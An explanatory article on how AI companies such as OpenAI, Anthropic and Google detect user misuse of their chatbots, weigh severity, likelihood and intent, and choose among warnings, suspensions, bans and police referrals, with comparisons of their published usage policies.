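# How AI companies grade misuse and decide on warnings, bans and police referrals

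## What can an AI company do when it finds misuse?

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish usage policies that ban uses of their models such as planning an attack, running a fraud or producing sexual material involving children. Misuse means a person breaking these rules, as opposed to a model going wrong on its own.

Much of the search for misuse is automatic. A classifier (a model that sorts text, images or accounts into categories such as "violent threat" or "harmless") flags anything that may break the policy. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, staff may then review the flagged content. A person or a piece of software then chooses a response, and the options go beyond refusing to answer and closing the account.

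### The range of responses

Roughly from mildest to most serious, a company can:

1. refuse a request, or answer it with the dangerous detail left out;
2. end the chat;
3. warn the user;
4. limit what the account can do, or how fast;
5. suspend the account for a time;
6. ban it for good;
7. ban the same person's other accounts;
8. alert a parent, or a contact the user has named;
9. share information about the user with other companies;
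10. sue;
11. report the user to the police on its own initiative, which is called a referral.

The order is only rough. The measures up to and including the ban on linked accounts involve only the company and the user, and they take progressively more away from the user. The later ones involve someone else. An alert to a parent may be a smaller loss to a teenager than a ban, but it tells another person that something private came up. OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user. A company also doesn't have to go through the list in order, and can ban a user for a first offence if it is serious enough.

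Refusal takes the least extra work because the model does it while answering. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions or planning help that could enable violence, but still to discuss violence as history, news or fiction without operational detail. Anthropic also reserves the right to "block or modify model outputs" when a prompt breaks its policy, according to *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas objects that the company could do this without telling the user. That seems a fair worry, because users can see a refusal but may mistake a weakened answer for the model's best.

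On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would take a user's recent chats into account. If they contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously whenever the information could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It will also be able to end a chat by itself when someone seems to be fixating on violence. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

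A warning does not restrict the account. According to its help page on account warnings, OpenAI uses them to tell users that their activity may conflict with its rules and that they may lose their account if they continue. Some warnings include a deadline for fixing the problem. Limits on features are more varied. OpenAI can stop a user from sharing a particular chat, hide a customised version of ChatGPT from its public store, or remove posts from its forum. Anthropic can throttle an account, reducing how fast it can send requests.

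Unlike a suspension, a ban is permanent unless the user appeals and wins. Anthropic still lets banned consumers log in to appeal, delete the account or export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Without that step, a determined user could get around a ban by doing little more than registering again.

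Alerts to third parties serve a partly different purpose. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), since July 2026 OpenAI has notified parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme that lets adults name a friend or relative to be alerted about self-harm. If the automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small trained team then reviews the conversation, aiming to finish within an hour. Only if the team agrees does the contact get a short message suggesting that they check in, and it doesn't include a transcript. It would be odd to call this a sanction, since the user may not have broken any rule, but it relies on the same flags and the same kind of human review as sanctions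 do.

An AI company can share information about misuse with other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that organised misuse seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay on one AI model, so a ban by one company may leave most of an operation running. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* makes the same case about child predators and calls for coordination across many organisations.

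Terms of use are a contract, so a company could in principle sue a user for breaking them, but OpenAI's own list of enforcement actions doesn't include lawsuits. The lawsuits that matter most for this subject are the ones victims bring against the company.

Finally, a company can refer a case to the police. OpenAI's stated test for a referral is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it reported making more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Government data requests start with the authorities, so they don't measure how often the company itself contacts the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 146 government requests for the content of users' data from January to June 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests.

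### Severity, likelihood and intent

The choice of response depends on three judgements that people often confuse. Severity is how bad the act would be if someone carried it out. Likelihood is the chance that harm follows. Intent is what the user means to do.

Suppose three people ask a chatbot, in the same words, how much of a certain garden poison would kill someone and how quickly it works. One is a novelist writing a murder scene, another is a mother who has just found her two-year-old next to an open bottle, and the third is a man who wants to kill his brother.

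The worst outcome in each case is a death, so severity can't distinguish them. The novelist means no harm and almost certainly won't cause any. The model can describe the symptoms and leave out the dose, which the scene doesn't need. The mother means no harm either, but harm is quite likely and may already have begun. A refusal would be about the worst response she could get, because she needs to be told to call a poison centre now. A system that treated a high chance of death as a sign of guilt would fail her badly.

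In the case of the brother, the intent is clear but the likelihood of harm is uncertain. If the man has written that the bottle of poison is in his car and that the two of them are having dinner on Friday, the case for both banning him and calling the police is strong. If he has been raging for an hour about a brother on another continent and has no poison, the company may well ban him anyway, but whether it should report him is much harder to say.

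Intent is hard to judge because people with different intentions can ask the same question. The company has to infer intent from context, such as earlier messages or repeated attempts to get round a refusal, and a would-be poisoner can claim to be a novelist. OpenAI gives this difficulty as a reason for human review, since automated systems may catch a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

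OpenAI's published criteria treat severity, likelihood and intent differently. OpenAI says that when enforcing its policies in general, it weighs legal requirements, the severity of the violation, and past or repeat violations. That list leaves out likelihood and intent, though repeat violations may be a rough indication of intent. For example, someone who rewords a refused request for the tenth time is probably not just curious. In violence cases, OpenAI says reviewers do consider whether a user may go on to act, and the test for a referral is almost entirely about likelihood. So a conversation can be bad enough for a ban without meeting the test for a referral.

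For some subjects, OpenAI no longer considers intent. Under the October 2026 changes, ChatGPT will not reconstruct a past mass attack, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", as Constantin quotes the company. The new limits on practical weapons information for teenagers also apply to accounts with no sign of violent intent. Some historians and curious sixteen-year-olds will get worse answers. That may be acceptable when the only consequence is a less detailed answer, but a rule for bans that ignored intent in the same way would exclude many novelists.

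### Whom the company can reach

All of this assumes the user has an account, which is the simplest case. Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly has a contract with the developer, which stores their chat history and can apply nearly every response on the list.

Many people use a model through another company's product. A business can buy access through an API, a programming interface that lets its own software send requests to the model and use the replies. A travel agency's chatbot might run on Claude, for example, even though the agency's customers have never signed up with Anthropic. Anthropic's contract is then with the agency, so its warnings and bans apply to the agency too, even if only one customer in ten thousand caused the problem. Anthropic partly allows for this by tying warnings for API customers to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account",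 which suggests that it gives more weight to the overall pattern than to a single bad prompt. It can also put a whole organisation on hold over unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing.

The developer can do little about the agency's customer directly. It may see the text that passes through the API but will often not know who wrote it, and features like parent alerts are part of ChatGPT, not of other firms' products. Only the agency can warn or ban that person. Developers therefore leave some of the moderation to the businesses that use their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) points to the moderation tools the company gives businesses for their own users, and on its help page about warnings, OpenAI suggests that businesses run content through one of these tools.

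A business that only passes requests along is a harder case, because its customers get more or less the bare model without dealing directly with the developer. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required such intermediaries to get its approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that an app with a model built into its own features does not need approval for that reason alone, though it must still follow the other rules. In effect, OpenAI is asking the intermediaries to do policing that it can't do itself. They must also keep safeguards in line with OpenAI's standards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement, according to a Chinese news item, 东方财富网's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026).

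Even this is unavailable with an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy and run it privately. The developer then cannot flag conversations or warn users. One commenter in *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, wrote that "there is no account to 'ban'". The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

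The developer of an open-weight model is left with persuasion and steps it can take before release. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, although people who hold the weights can retrain it. It can attach a licence and try to sue those who break it, if it can identify them. It can also publish safety tools and hope that others use them. When OpenAI released teen-safety policies for developers to build on, it could only "strongly encourage" them to adapt and extend the material. A company that hosts an open-weight model as an online service has user accounts and can ban people, but the developer has that power only if it is also the host.

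### What outsiders can see

The policies are the easiest evidence to get. Both companies brought in new versions in November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that some changes draw on misuse the company had seen over the past year, including state propaganda offices running networks of fake accounts. Policies are good evidence of what a company forbids but much weaker evidence of what it does when it finds misuse, because they nearly always describe what it "may" do. ConductAtlas recorded a change in Anthropic's wording from "may throttle, suspend, or terminate" access to a longer version that adds warnings and limits. The new version lists more possible responses but doesn't indicate which one users should expect.

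Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. The number of bans is hard to read as a measure of misuse because Anthropic also bans accounts created from countries it doesn't serve. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI didn't break down its 200-odd referrals either. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention for early 2027.

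Case reports include details that totals leave out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the company's ban on a cluster of accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute's website carried copied academic papers and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The report gives a good deal of detail about how the operation worked and shows that its audience was small. But OpenAI chose the case, and readers can't tell from cases a company has chosen how many it missed or how it treated the borderline ones.

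Court and police records are rarer, and the company has less control over what they contain. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes one case. A financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI reviewed the conversation and told the FBI. Police arrested him, he pleaded guilty, and the court gave him eight years' probation. His lawyer said that he had never owned a gun, which bears directly on how likely he was to carry out the threat, and which OpenAI could hardly have learned from the chat.

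Lawsuits may reveal more about how companies make these decisions. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Victims and their families are now suing, and they want the chat logs and the company's internal decision records, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*.

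They have to ask a court because companies do not publish this material. OpenAI writes that it assesses high-risk cases with "structured criteria", but its public account of the process does not list them. When it released the teen-safety policies, it also acknowledged that they "do not reflect the full extent" of its internal ones. The public sees little of individual decisions either. A banned user may get a notice with reasons and can post it online, but that shows only one side of one case. When a reviewer decides that a flagged conversation is harmless, people outside the company hear about it only if the decision turns out to have been wrong.

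## How do published policies rank forbidden uses?

Published policies mostly don't rank forbidden uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules on what people may not do with their models, but none of them gives each violation a severity tier, a level based on how much harm it did or could do. They also don't specify which sanction each violation brings, except in part for child sexual abuse.

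### OpenAI's list

OpenAI's current policy, in force since 20 November 2026, groups its bans by topic: protecting people, privacy, young people, people's ability to make their own decisions, and the training of other models. The first topic covers terrorism, but also real-money gambling and "unsolicited safety testing", which presumably means probing the models for weaknesses without an invitation. Academic dishonesty is listed one line above fraud and scams. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT and a man who uses ChatGPT to design a bomb have both broken the policy, but nothing in it indicates how differently OpenAI would treat them.

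The amount of detail in the policy is no guide to severity either. A single line covers all weapons development, from conventional arms to nuclear devices, while the ban on training rival models gets a whole section, with separate entries for preparing training data, scoring a model's answers and choosing which examples to train on. That section is probably longer because the rule is technical and firms with lawyers will search it for gaps. In its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), OpenAI describes the new wording as a clarification of existing restrictions. It defends the ban on safety grounds, arguing that training on a model's output can transfer its abilities without its safeguards. The ban also protects OpenAI's business, and it's unclear which concern would decide the penalty.

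OpenAI's policy covers the penalties for nearly all forbidden uses in one sentence. People who break the rules or get around the safeguards "may lose access to our systems or experience other penalties". Child sexual abuse is the only category that OpenAI commits, in the policy, to reporting to an outside body. It reports apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and related conduct to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that receives such reports. This commitment does not specify what happens to the user's account.

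The policy has no rule about repeat offenders, although OpenAI writes elsewhere that it considers past violations. Intent matters only where the wording of a particular ban requires it, as with fraud, which is deliberate by definition. A user can break other rules through carelessness, such as the one against using someone's likeness without consent in a way that could be mistaken for real. The ban on unsolicited safety testing applies even to a researcher who tests ChatGPT's safeguards to report the flaws to OpenAI. Her good intentions might reduce her penalty, but she can't tell that from the policy.

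OpenAI's rules used to be more finely graded, at least for businesses. According to the policy's changelog, in 2021 OpenAI kept a list of uses it would almost always approve and a list of uses it disallowed, along with detailed case-by-case requirements. Developers also had to register their applications. OpenAI dropped registration on 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, and said it would monitor for violations both automatically and manually. The old system sorted products before launch, which is easier than sorting people afterwards because a product usually comes with a description of its purpose.

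### Exceptions for approved users

Some of OpenAI's bans also depend on who the user is. The company can exempt a partner from certain restrictions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. The exemption covers only that partner and that use. A police force that has ChatGPT sort through intelligence reports without OpenAI's approval is breaking the policy, even if another force has permission to do the same work. Even with approval, OpenAI requires human judgement over high-stakes decisions such as the use of force, and it rules out mass domestic surveillance.

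Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows similar arrangements. Anthropic may sign contracts with government customers that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. It also runs verification programmes through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. Without these programmes, automatic blocking could stop legitimate security testers, whose requests can look very much like an attacker's. Anthropic adds that a blocked request does not by itself mean that the user has violated the policy.

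Exceptions make any ranking of acts incomplete, since an act that violates the policy for one customer can be a paid service for another. They also make the published rules less informative. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's 2024 Stanford comparison of 30 developers, points out that a company in a restricted industry might negotiate a permissive contract while regulators and the public might still believe that the published policy applied. OpenAI and Anthropic partly address this by disclosing that they grant exceptions, but their usage policies don't name the customers who have them.

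### Anthropic's bans and conditions

Anthropic's policy has more structure. ConductAtlas, which dates the current version to 12 November 2026, describes the policy's categories as "tiered". The tiers sort uses by whether Anthropic allows them and on what terms, not by how severe a violation is.

The top category has fifteen groups of prohibitions that apply to every user, on subjects such as weapons, attacks on computer systems, and fraud. "High-risk" uses rank below these, and Anthropic allows them under conditions. They include recommendations that affect a particular person in any of eleven areas, such as medicine, credit, housing and employment. If a landlord has Claude rank the applicants for a flat, a qualified person with the authority to change the ranking must review it before the landlord acts on it, and the applicants must be told that AI was involved. If Claude controls a machine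 that could hurt someone, such as a robot arm or a drone, a qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time. The machine must also enforce its own limits, such as on speed and force, regardless of the model's commands.

Anthropic comes closest to publishing a scale of harm in the exclusions. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim without human review where the law permits, but a human must review any decision to reject a claim or pay only part of it. Recommending a dose to a particular patient requires special safeguards, while explaining how a medicine works does not. In both examples, the stricter rule applies where a mistake would hurt someone who may have little chance to catch it.

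Anthropic has also widened these requirements. Its August 2025 *Usage policy update* limited them to cases where consumers see the model's output, and excluded dealings between businesses. The current rules apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, including a firm that screens job applicants who never see the output.

These distinctions don't carry over to the sanctions. Anthropic may choose anything from a warning to a ban, whether it suspects an insurer of skipping the human review or a gang of writing ransomware. Child safety is again the exception, because Anthropic commits to reporting CSAM and cases in which a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse to the "relevant authorities".

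Anthropic's fifteen groups of bans mix serious and minor matters, much as OpenAI's topics do. Phishing is in the same group as plagiarism. The group that covers promoting suicide also covers "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Anthropic's models. Because the cruelty must be "sustained", this is one of the few bans in which repetition is part of the offence. Another is the ban on returning under a different account after a ban, because only someone Anthropic has already banned, or a person helping them, can break it.

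Intent comes up more often in Anthropic's wording than in OpenAI's. Anthropic forbids unmasking an anonymous person in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Its rule against impersonation exempts parody, satire and fiction if the author makes clear what they are. The hacking rules exempt people who test systems they own or have permission to test, because authorisation is easier to establish than intent. Anthropic bans the sexualisation of children whatever the purpose, including in fiction and roleplay.

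The two companies also differ on some of the uses they forbid. OpenAI forbids political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's current rules on politics are mostly about deception, such as fake statements from a candidate or automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. A volunteer who has a chatbot draft an honest leaflet for a council election would break OpenAI's policy but probably not Anthropic's. This difference suggests that the companies don't judge an act's severity from the facts alone.

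### How Anthropic weighs harm

In April 2025 Anthropic published a framework for assessing the harms that its models might cause. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropics New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Todays Models* lists five kinds: physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to individual autonomy, meaning people's freedom to make their own decisions. Anthropic expects to add more. Within each kind it considers seven factors:

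- how likely the harm is;
- how large its scale would be;
- which groups of people it would affect;
- how long it would last;
- causality, presumably how directly the harm would follow from what the model does;
- the technology's contribution, presumably how much the AI adds to what a person could do anyway;
- how feasible it is to reduce the harm.

The seven factors help show why cases differ, but they have no weights, so two careful employees could go through all of them and still disagree about which case is worse. For example, one man might ask for ten thousand scam emails, each tailored to a different pensioner, while another asks how to make a nerve agent. The scam does economic harm, is quite likely to happen and would reach many people. The model also contributes a great deal to it, because writing that many personal emails by hand would take months. The nerve agent could kill, which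 is worse for each victim, but the chance of that may be tiny if the man has no laboratory. How much the model contributes depends on whether its answer goes beyond what he could find in a library.

The list doesn't include intent. That makes sense if the framework is mainly for deciding which safeguards a type of use needs, since Anthropic can't know the motives of everyone who will ask about poisons. But the framework would be a poor basis for sanctioning one person. The mother asking about garden poison has done nothing wrong, yet she would score high on likelihood and physical harm.

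It is only partly clear whether Anthropic uses the framework to choose sanctions. Blockchain News, a weaker source, reports that the company's enforcement measures depend on the type and severity of the harm and range from modifying prompts to blocking accounts. But neither this report nor the usage policy specifies which sanction applies to each level of harm.

### Google and xAI

Of these companies, Google explains most clearly how it handles repeat violations. Its help page on enforcing the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists five examples of misuse, from dangerous activities to child sexual abuse, without ranking them. Google notifies the user if it confirms a violation. Repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the person's use of Google's AI products, on their Google account, or on both. Account restrictions could be much more serious than losing a chatbot, because many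 people keep their email and family photos in their Google account.

Google writes about violations it has confirmed, while Anthropic writes about violations it suspects. This may only be a difference in drafting, but taken literally, it means Anthropic reserves the right to act on weaker evidence. Google also doesn't state what happens after a single very serious violation. Its wording doesn't rule out a stronger response than a notice, and it would be strange if someone who tried to generate child abuse images got only a notice the first time.

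| Company | Ranks violations? | Consequence tied to a category | Intent | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Reports child sexual abuse to NCMEC | Only through the wording of some bans | Absent from the policy, though OpenAI lists it elsewhere as a factor |
| Anthropic | No, but separates outright bans from uses allowed under conditions | Reports child sexual abuse to "relevant authorities" | Part of several bans | Part of a few bans |
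| Google | No | None on its enforcement page | Not mentioned, though attempts count | May lead to restrictions |

The terms of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, cover less. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that five companies had in November 2025 across fifteen categories of rules. Anthropic had rules in all fifteen, OpenAI in thirteen, Google in ten, the Chinese developer DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. These figures count only whether a company has any rule in a category, so a company with a single vague sentence on child safety gets the same credit as one with a page. Still, xAI had no specific rule at that time on developing weapons or on content that encourages suicide, and none against sexually explicit material in general.

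xAI did announce a consequence for one kind of misuse. People were using Grok to make sexual images of women and children, in some cases by feeding it women's photographs and asking it to undress them, and xAI stated that it would suspend users who did so. Davidson and colleagues write that little happened. They put the number of images at 20,000 or more between 25 December 2025 and their paper's date, 12 January 2026. A penalty tied to a specific violation is what most usage policies lack, but it won't deter many people if they can see others getting away with it.

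Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in December 2025, partly to see whether each company openly discussed how it responds to harmful comments. They recorded a hate speech policy for every company except xAI. This seems to contradict Davidson and colleagues, who found that all five companies in their sample, including xAI, banned incitement to violence and hateful behaviour. The two teams were most likely looking for different things, since a company can ban hate speech in its terms without explaining what it does when it finds some. Aaronson and Moreno also found that none of the four websites identified who in the company was accountable for responsible AI.

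### Meta, Mistral and Baidu

Klyman's comparison is a useful record of the rules at Meta, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese company Baidu as of 2024, but the companies may have rewritten them since. Klyman describes the typical policy of the time as one that lists banned content and lets the company punish users, for example by limiting how many queries they can make or by closing their accounts.

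Meta wrote the rules for its open-weight models into their licence. Its own chatbot has separate rules, and *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, a 2026 study of referral policies, cites terms for Meta's AI services that differ by region. In 2024 Meta and Mistral explicitly banned content about weapons and eating disorders. OpenAI and Anthropic had no explicit rule on eating disorders then but have one now, so lists of forbidden uses are evidently growing more alike on at least some subjects.

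Baidu's list contained offences absent from the American policies, such as "subverting state power" and damaging the honour of the state. Klyman traces these to Chinese regulatory guidance. China's July 2023 rules on generative AI services also require providers to act against illegal use, with increasingly severe measures that include warnings, limits on functions, and suspending or ending the service. The passage Klyman quotes doesn't match these measures to particular offences. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but not to enforce them.

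The companies' policies on violence differ mainly in how specific they are. Anthropic has separate bans on inciting violent extremism, giving material support to violent groups, and facilitating intimidation of individuals, and Davidson and colleagues judged its terms on violence the most extensive of the five they read. Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model put terrorism under the broad heading of criminal activities, in terms that Klyman found close to those of the model's licence. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes Baidu's 2025 report on its environmental and social record, which lists violence and terrorism among the harms of AI content and promises "targeted content governance measures". That phrase gives little indication of whether a user who makes a threat would face a refusal or a ban.

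Companies have become somewhat more open since Klyman wrote. He cited a 2023 survey of ten leading developers. All ten disclosed what they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced their rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Today OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe their possible sanctions and offer an appeal.

### Should companies publish their rankings?

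A company has a fair case for not publishing its severity tiers, partly because categories are too broad to rank. Academic dishonesty ranges from cheating on a first-year essay, which is minor, to a doctor having a model invent patient data for a drug trial, which could kill people. If OpenAI had published a low tier for the whole category, it would have to either treat the doctor leniently or break its own rule. Catch-all clauses avoid this problem and, as Klyman notes, also let a policy cover misuse that nobody has thought of yet.

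Another worry is that people will stay just below any published threshold. If a company announced that the sixth scam message leads to a ban, a scammer would send five from each account. Publishing could also create legal trouble, because a company that had promised to ban everyone in the top tier might have to explain in court why it missed someone.

The first argument for publishing is that people should be able to find out what they risk before they act. This matters most to those who work near the edge of the rules for good reasons. Davidson and colleagues complain that terms change unpredictably and are often vague or contradictory, so researchers have to guess whether their reading matches the company's. Someone studying how extremists recruit teenagers may need a model to analyse hateful messages all day. She might accept the risk of a warning, but she may well drop the project if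 she could lose an account that her whole laboratory depends on. Klyman reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for safety research, when none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for it.

Davidson and colleagues also point out that hardly anyone reads terms of service, which weakens the argument from notice. A company could address this by stating the tier in the warning itself, so that the person who most needs the information gets it without having to read the terms first.

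The other reason to publish the tiers is consistency. If one reviewer bans a user for a violent joke and another lets a similar joke pass, the company might catch the difference using an internal ranking, but nobody outside would know. With published tiers, a banned user could at least argue on appeal that the reviewer had put the case in the wrong tier.

Some published details would make gaming much easier than others. A scammer would benefit greatly from knowing exactly how many flags trigger a review, but not from reading that the company treats fraud as worse than a ghostwritten essay, which he already knew. A company could therefore publish broad tiers based on harm, with a range of sanctions for each, and keep its detection methods and thresholds secret. Google already does a little of this when it warns that repeated violations may bring restrictions without saying how many. Some gaming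 of the lowest tier would remain, since a student who learns that a first offence brings only a warning might treat that as permission to cheat on one essay. That seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of letting the researcher know what sanctions she could face.

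## How does a flagged conversation lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban?

OpenAI has published more about this process than Anthropic or Google, so this example follows OpenAI's version. Suppose a man who has just lost his job asks ChatGPT to help him write a letter complaining about his former manager. The first letter is reasonable. Three evenings later he asks for an anonymous note that will make her scared to come to work, and then for ways to find out when she leaves the office.

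### Detection

In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI says it looks for violations with automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and other monitoring it doesn't specify, but it doesn't explain which tool does what. Blocklists are presumably lists of words or links that trigger a flag wherever they appear. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before answering, so it should be better than a simple classifier at judging where a long conversation is heading.

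Hash-matching turns an image or video into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known CSAM. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends that developers use a version that still finds a match after someone resizes or compresses the file. Hash-matching can't detect a new image, because there is no stored fingerprint to match.

The man in the example hasn't uploaded anything, so hash-matching doesn't help. A classifier for threats would probably flag the note. The question about when the manager leaves work is harder to flag, because someone planning a surprise party could ask it, and it looks worrying only after the note. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says it has improved how ChatGPT recognises warning signs that build up over a long conversation.

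Some cases start with a person instead. Users can report a chat that someone has shared with them. OpenAI's investigators also search for particular kinds of abuse, such as scams, according to its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). That law requires online services to explain and count their moderation decisions.

The immediate response to a flag is usually mild. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company will typically either warn the user that the content may break its rules or block the answer. It bans people for "egregious behavior" only in very limited circumstances. So the man who asked for the note might get nothing worse than a refusal that evening, while his conversation waits for a reviewer.

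### Human review

Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, according to the April post. In this case the reviewer would see that the man began with an ordinary complaint, which counts slightly in his favour, but that he asked about the manager's movements straight after the note, which counts against him.

A person may not look at every flag. The April post suggests that one does, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated six days later, says only that its team "may" review flagged content. The post is about violence and the page covers all violations, so OpenAI may review every flag for violence and a selection of the rest. According to the 2024 report, the violations that can lose someone their account typically come from manual review, and internal experts regularly check the reviewers'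 work.

A reviewer can dismiss a flag they think is harmless or lower its priority, and can pass on a case they aren't sure about for a more detailed look. If the reviewer finds a violation, OpenAI can sanction the user. The reviewer also considers whether the user may commit violence. A small share of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, go to a deeper investigation that can end in a referral to the police.

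These outcomes can overlap. The man could lose his account for requesting the note and also be investigated for his interest in the manager's movements. If he had asked only for the note, and the next morning for help with his CV, a reviewer might reasonably have stopped at a warning. It isn't clear from OpenAI's published rules which of these he would get, though the company writes that it has "zero tolerance" for people using its tools to help commit violence. When OpenAI decides that an offence warrants a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately and may also close the person's other accounts. This can fail, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who had a second account.

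### Counting violations

OpenAI's choice of sanction depends on severity, legal requirements, past violations, the service the person was using, and the law or policy at issue, according to the 2024 report. OpenAI hasn't published how it combines these factors.

According to OpenAI, in 2024 an automated system recorded each account's policy violations and warned the user that the account might be closed. After repeated misuse, OpenAI could cut off the service in question, close the whole account, or both. The company said it automated this process to tell a very large number of users about the rules and to treat those who kept breaking them promptly and consistently. Human reviewers typically judged the violations that could lead to an account being closed.

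It is less clear how the system works today. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions automated tools and human oversight only in general terms and doesn't describe the tally. The company's current help page links warnings to later account closure, as it did in 2024, but doesn't specify how many warnings a user gets or whether an old violation stops counting.

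According to the 2025 letter, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service in its reporting, although an earlier version of its help page *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* told users that a warning is "not an immediate suspension". Anyone who reads the 2025 data without the letter could conclude that OpenAI locked out many people who only received a message.

A tally of violations can rank users differently if it takes severity into account. Suppose a café owner asks ChatGPT ten times for fake reviews of her café, and another user asks once, in earnest, how to derail a passenger train. A plain count would give the café owner ten points and the other user one. A weighted count might give one point for a minor violation and fifty for a serious one, so the café owner would still have ten points but the other user would have fifty.

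| Account | Violations | Plain count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café owner | 10 minor | 10 | 10 |
| Train user | 1 serious | 1 | 50 |

Under the plain count, the café owner is the worse offender. If the company banned people at five points, she would lose her account after her fifth review, while the other user would still be four violations short of a ban. The weighted count reverses the order, as would any weight above ten for the serious request.

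Weights also cause a problem because small offences add up. With these numbers, a café owner who asked for fifty-one fake reviews would rank above the person who wanted to derail a train. A company could avoid this by capping the total points for minor violations, so that no number of fake reviews would equal an attempt at mass murder.

OpenAI's 2024 process combines the two. OpenAI keeps a tally of ordinary violations but can close an account for an egregious one regardless of the tally, which has the same effect as giving that violation a very large weight. That should catch the train user. However, the 2024 report's two examples of egregious violations are uploading CSAM and repeatedly uploading other content that breaks the rules. Enough lesser uploads can therefore apparently lead to the same sanction as an image of child abuse, even though they do far less harm.

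A tally of violations gives people little protection from mistakes when reviewers keep making the same one. If reviewers wrongly found a violation in one harmless chat in twenty, the chance of ten mistakes in a row would be about one in ten trillion, but only if each mistake were independent of the others. Mistakes about the same person seldom are. A crime novelist who writes about stabbings every day may be misunderstood in the same way every day, and her tenth violation is then hardly better evidence than her first. A second reviewer would be most useful when someone could be banned for a single serious request, because that decision depends on one judgement.

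### Ended chats and paused accounts

Under measures announced on 30 October 2026, OpenAI may also pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several chats in which the user seemed to be fixating on violence. This adds a step between a warning, which leaves the user's access unchanged, and a ban, which ends it.

These measures count ended chats, and an ended chat isn't necessarily a violation. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of stabbing someone they love. The thoughts horrify them, and they may ask for reassurance repeatedly. An automated system could mistake this for fixation. OpenAI is working with mental health and violence prevention experts on these measures, but Bot Mutiny points out that it hasn't defined the warning signs or published how many chats it has ended or accounts it has paused. The reports by Bot Mutiny and Constantin also don't mention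 a human check before a pause. If there isn't one, a person in distress could lose access because of several automated guesses.

The man with the grudge might well face this measure first. If he came back every night to write about hurting his manager, ChatGPT could cut him off several times before a reviewer decided what to do. That would at least interrupt him, but it might also lead him to switch to another chatbot.

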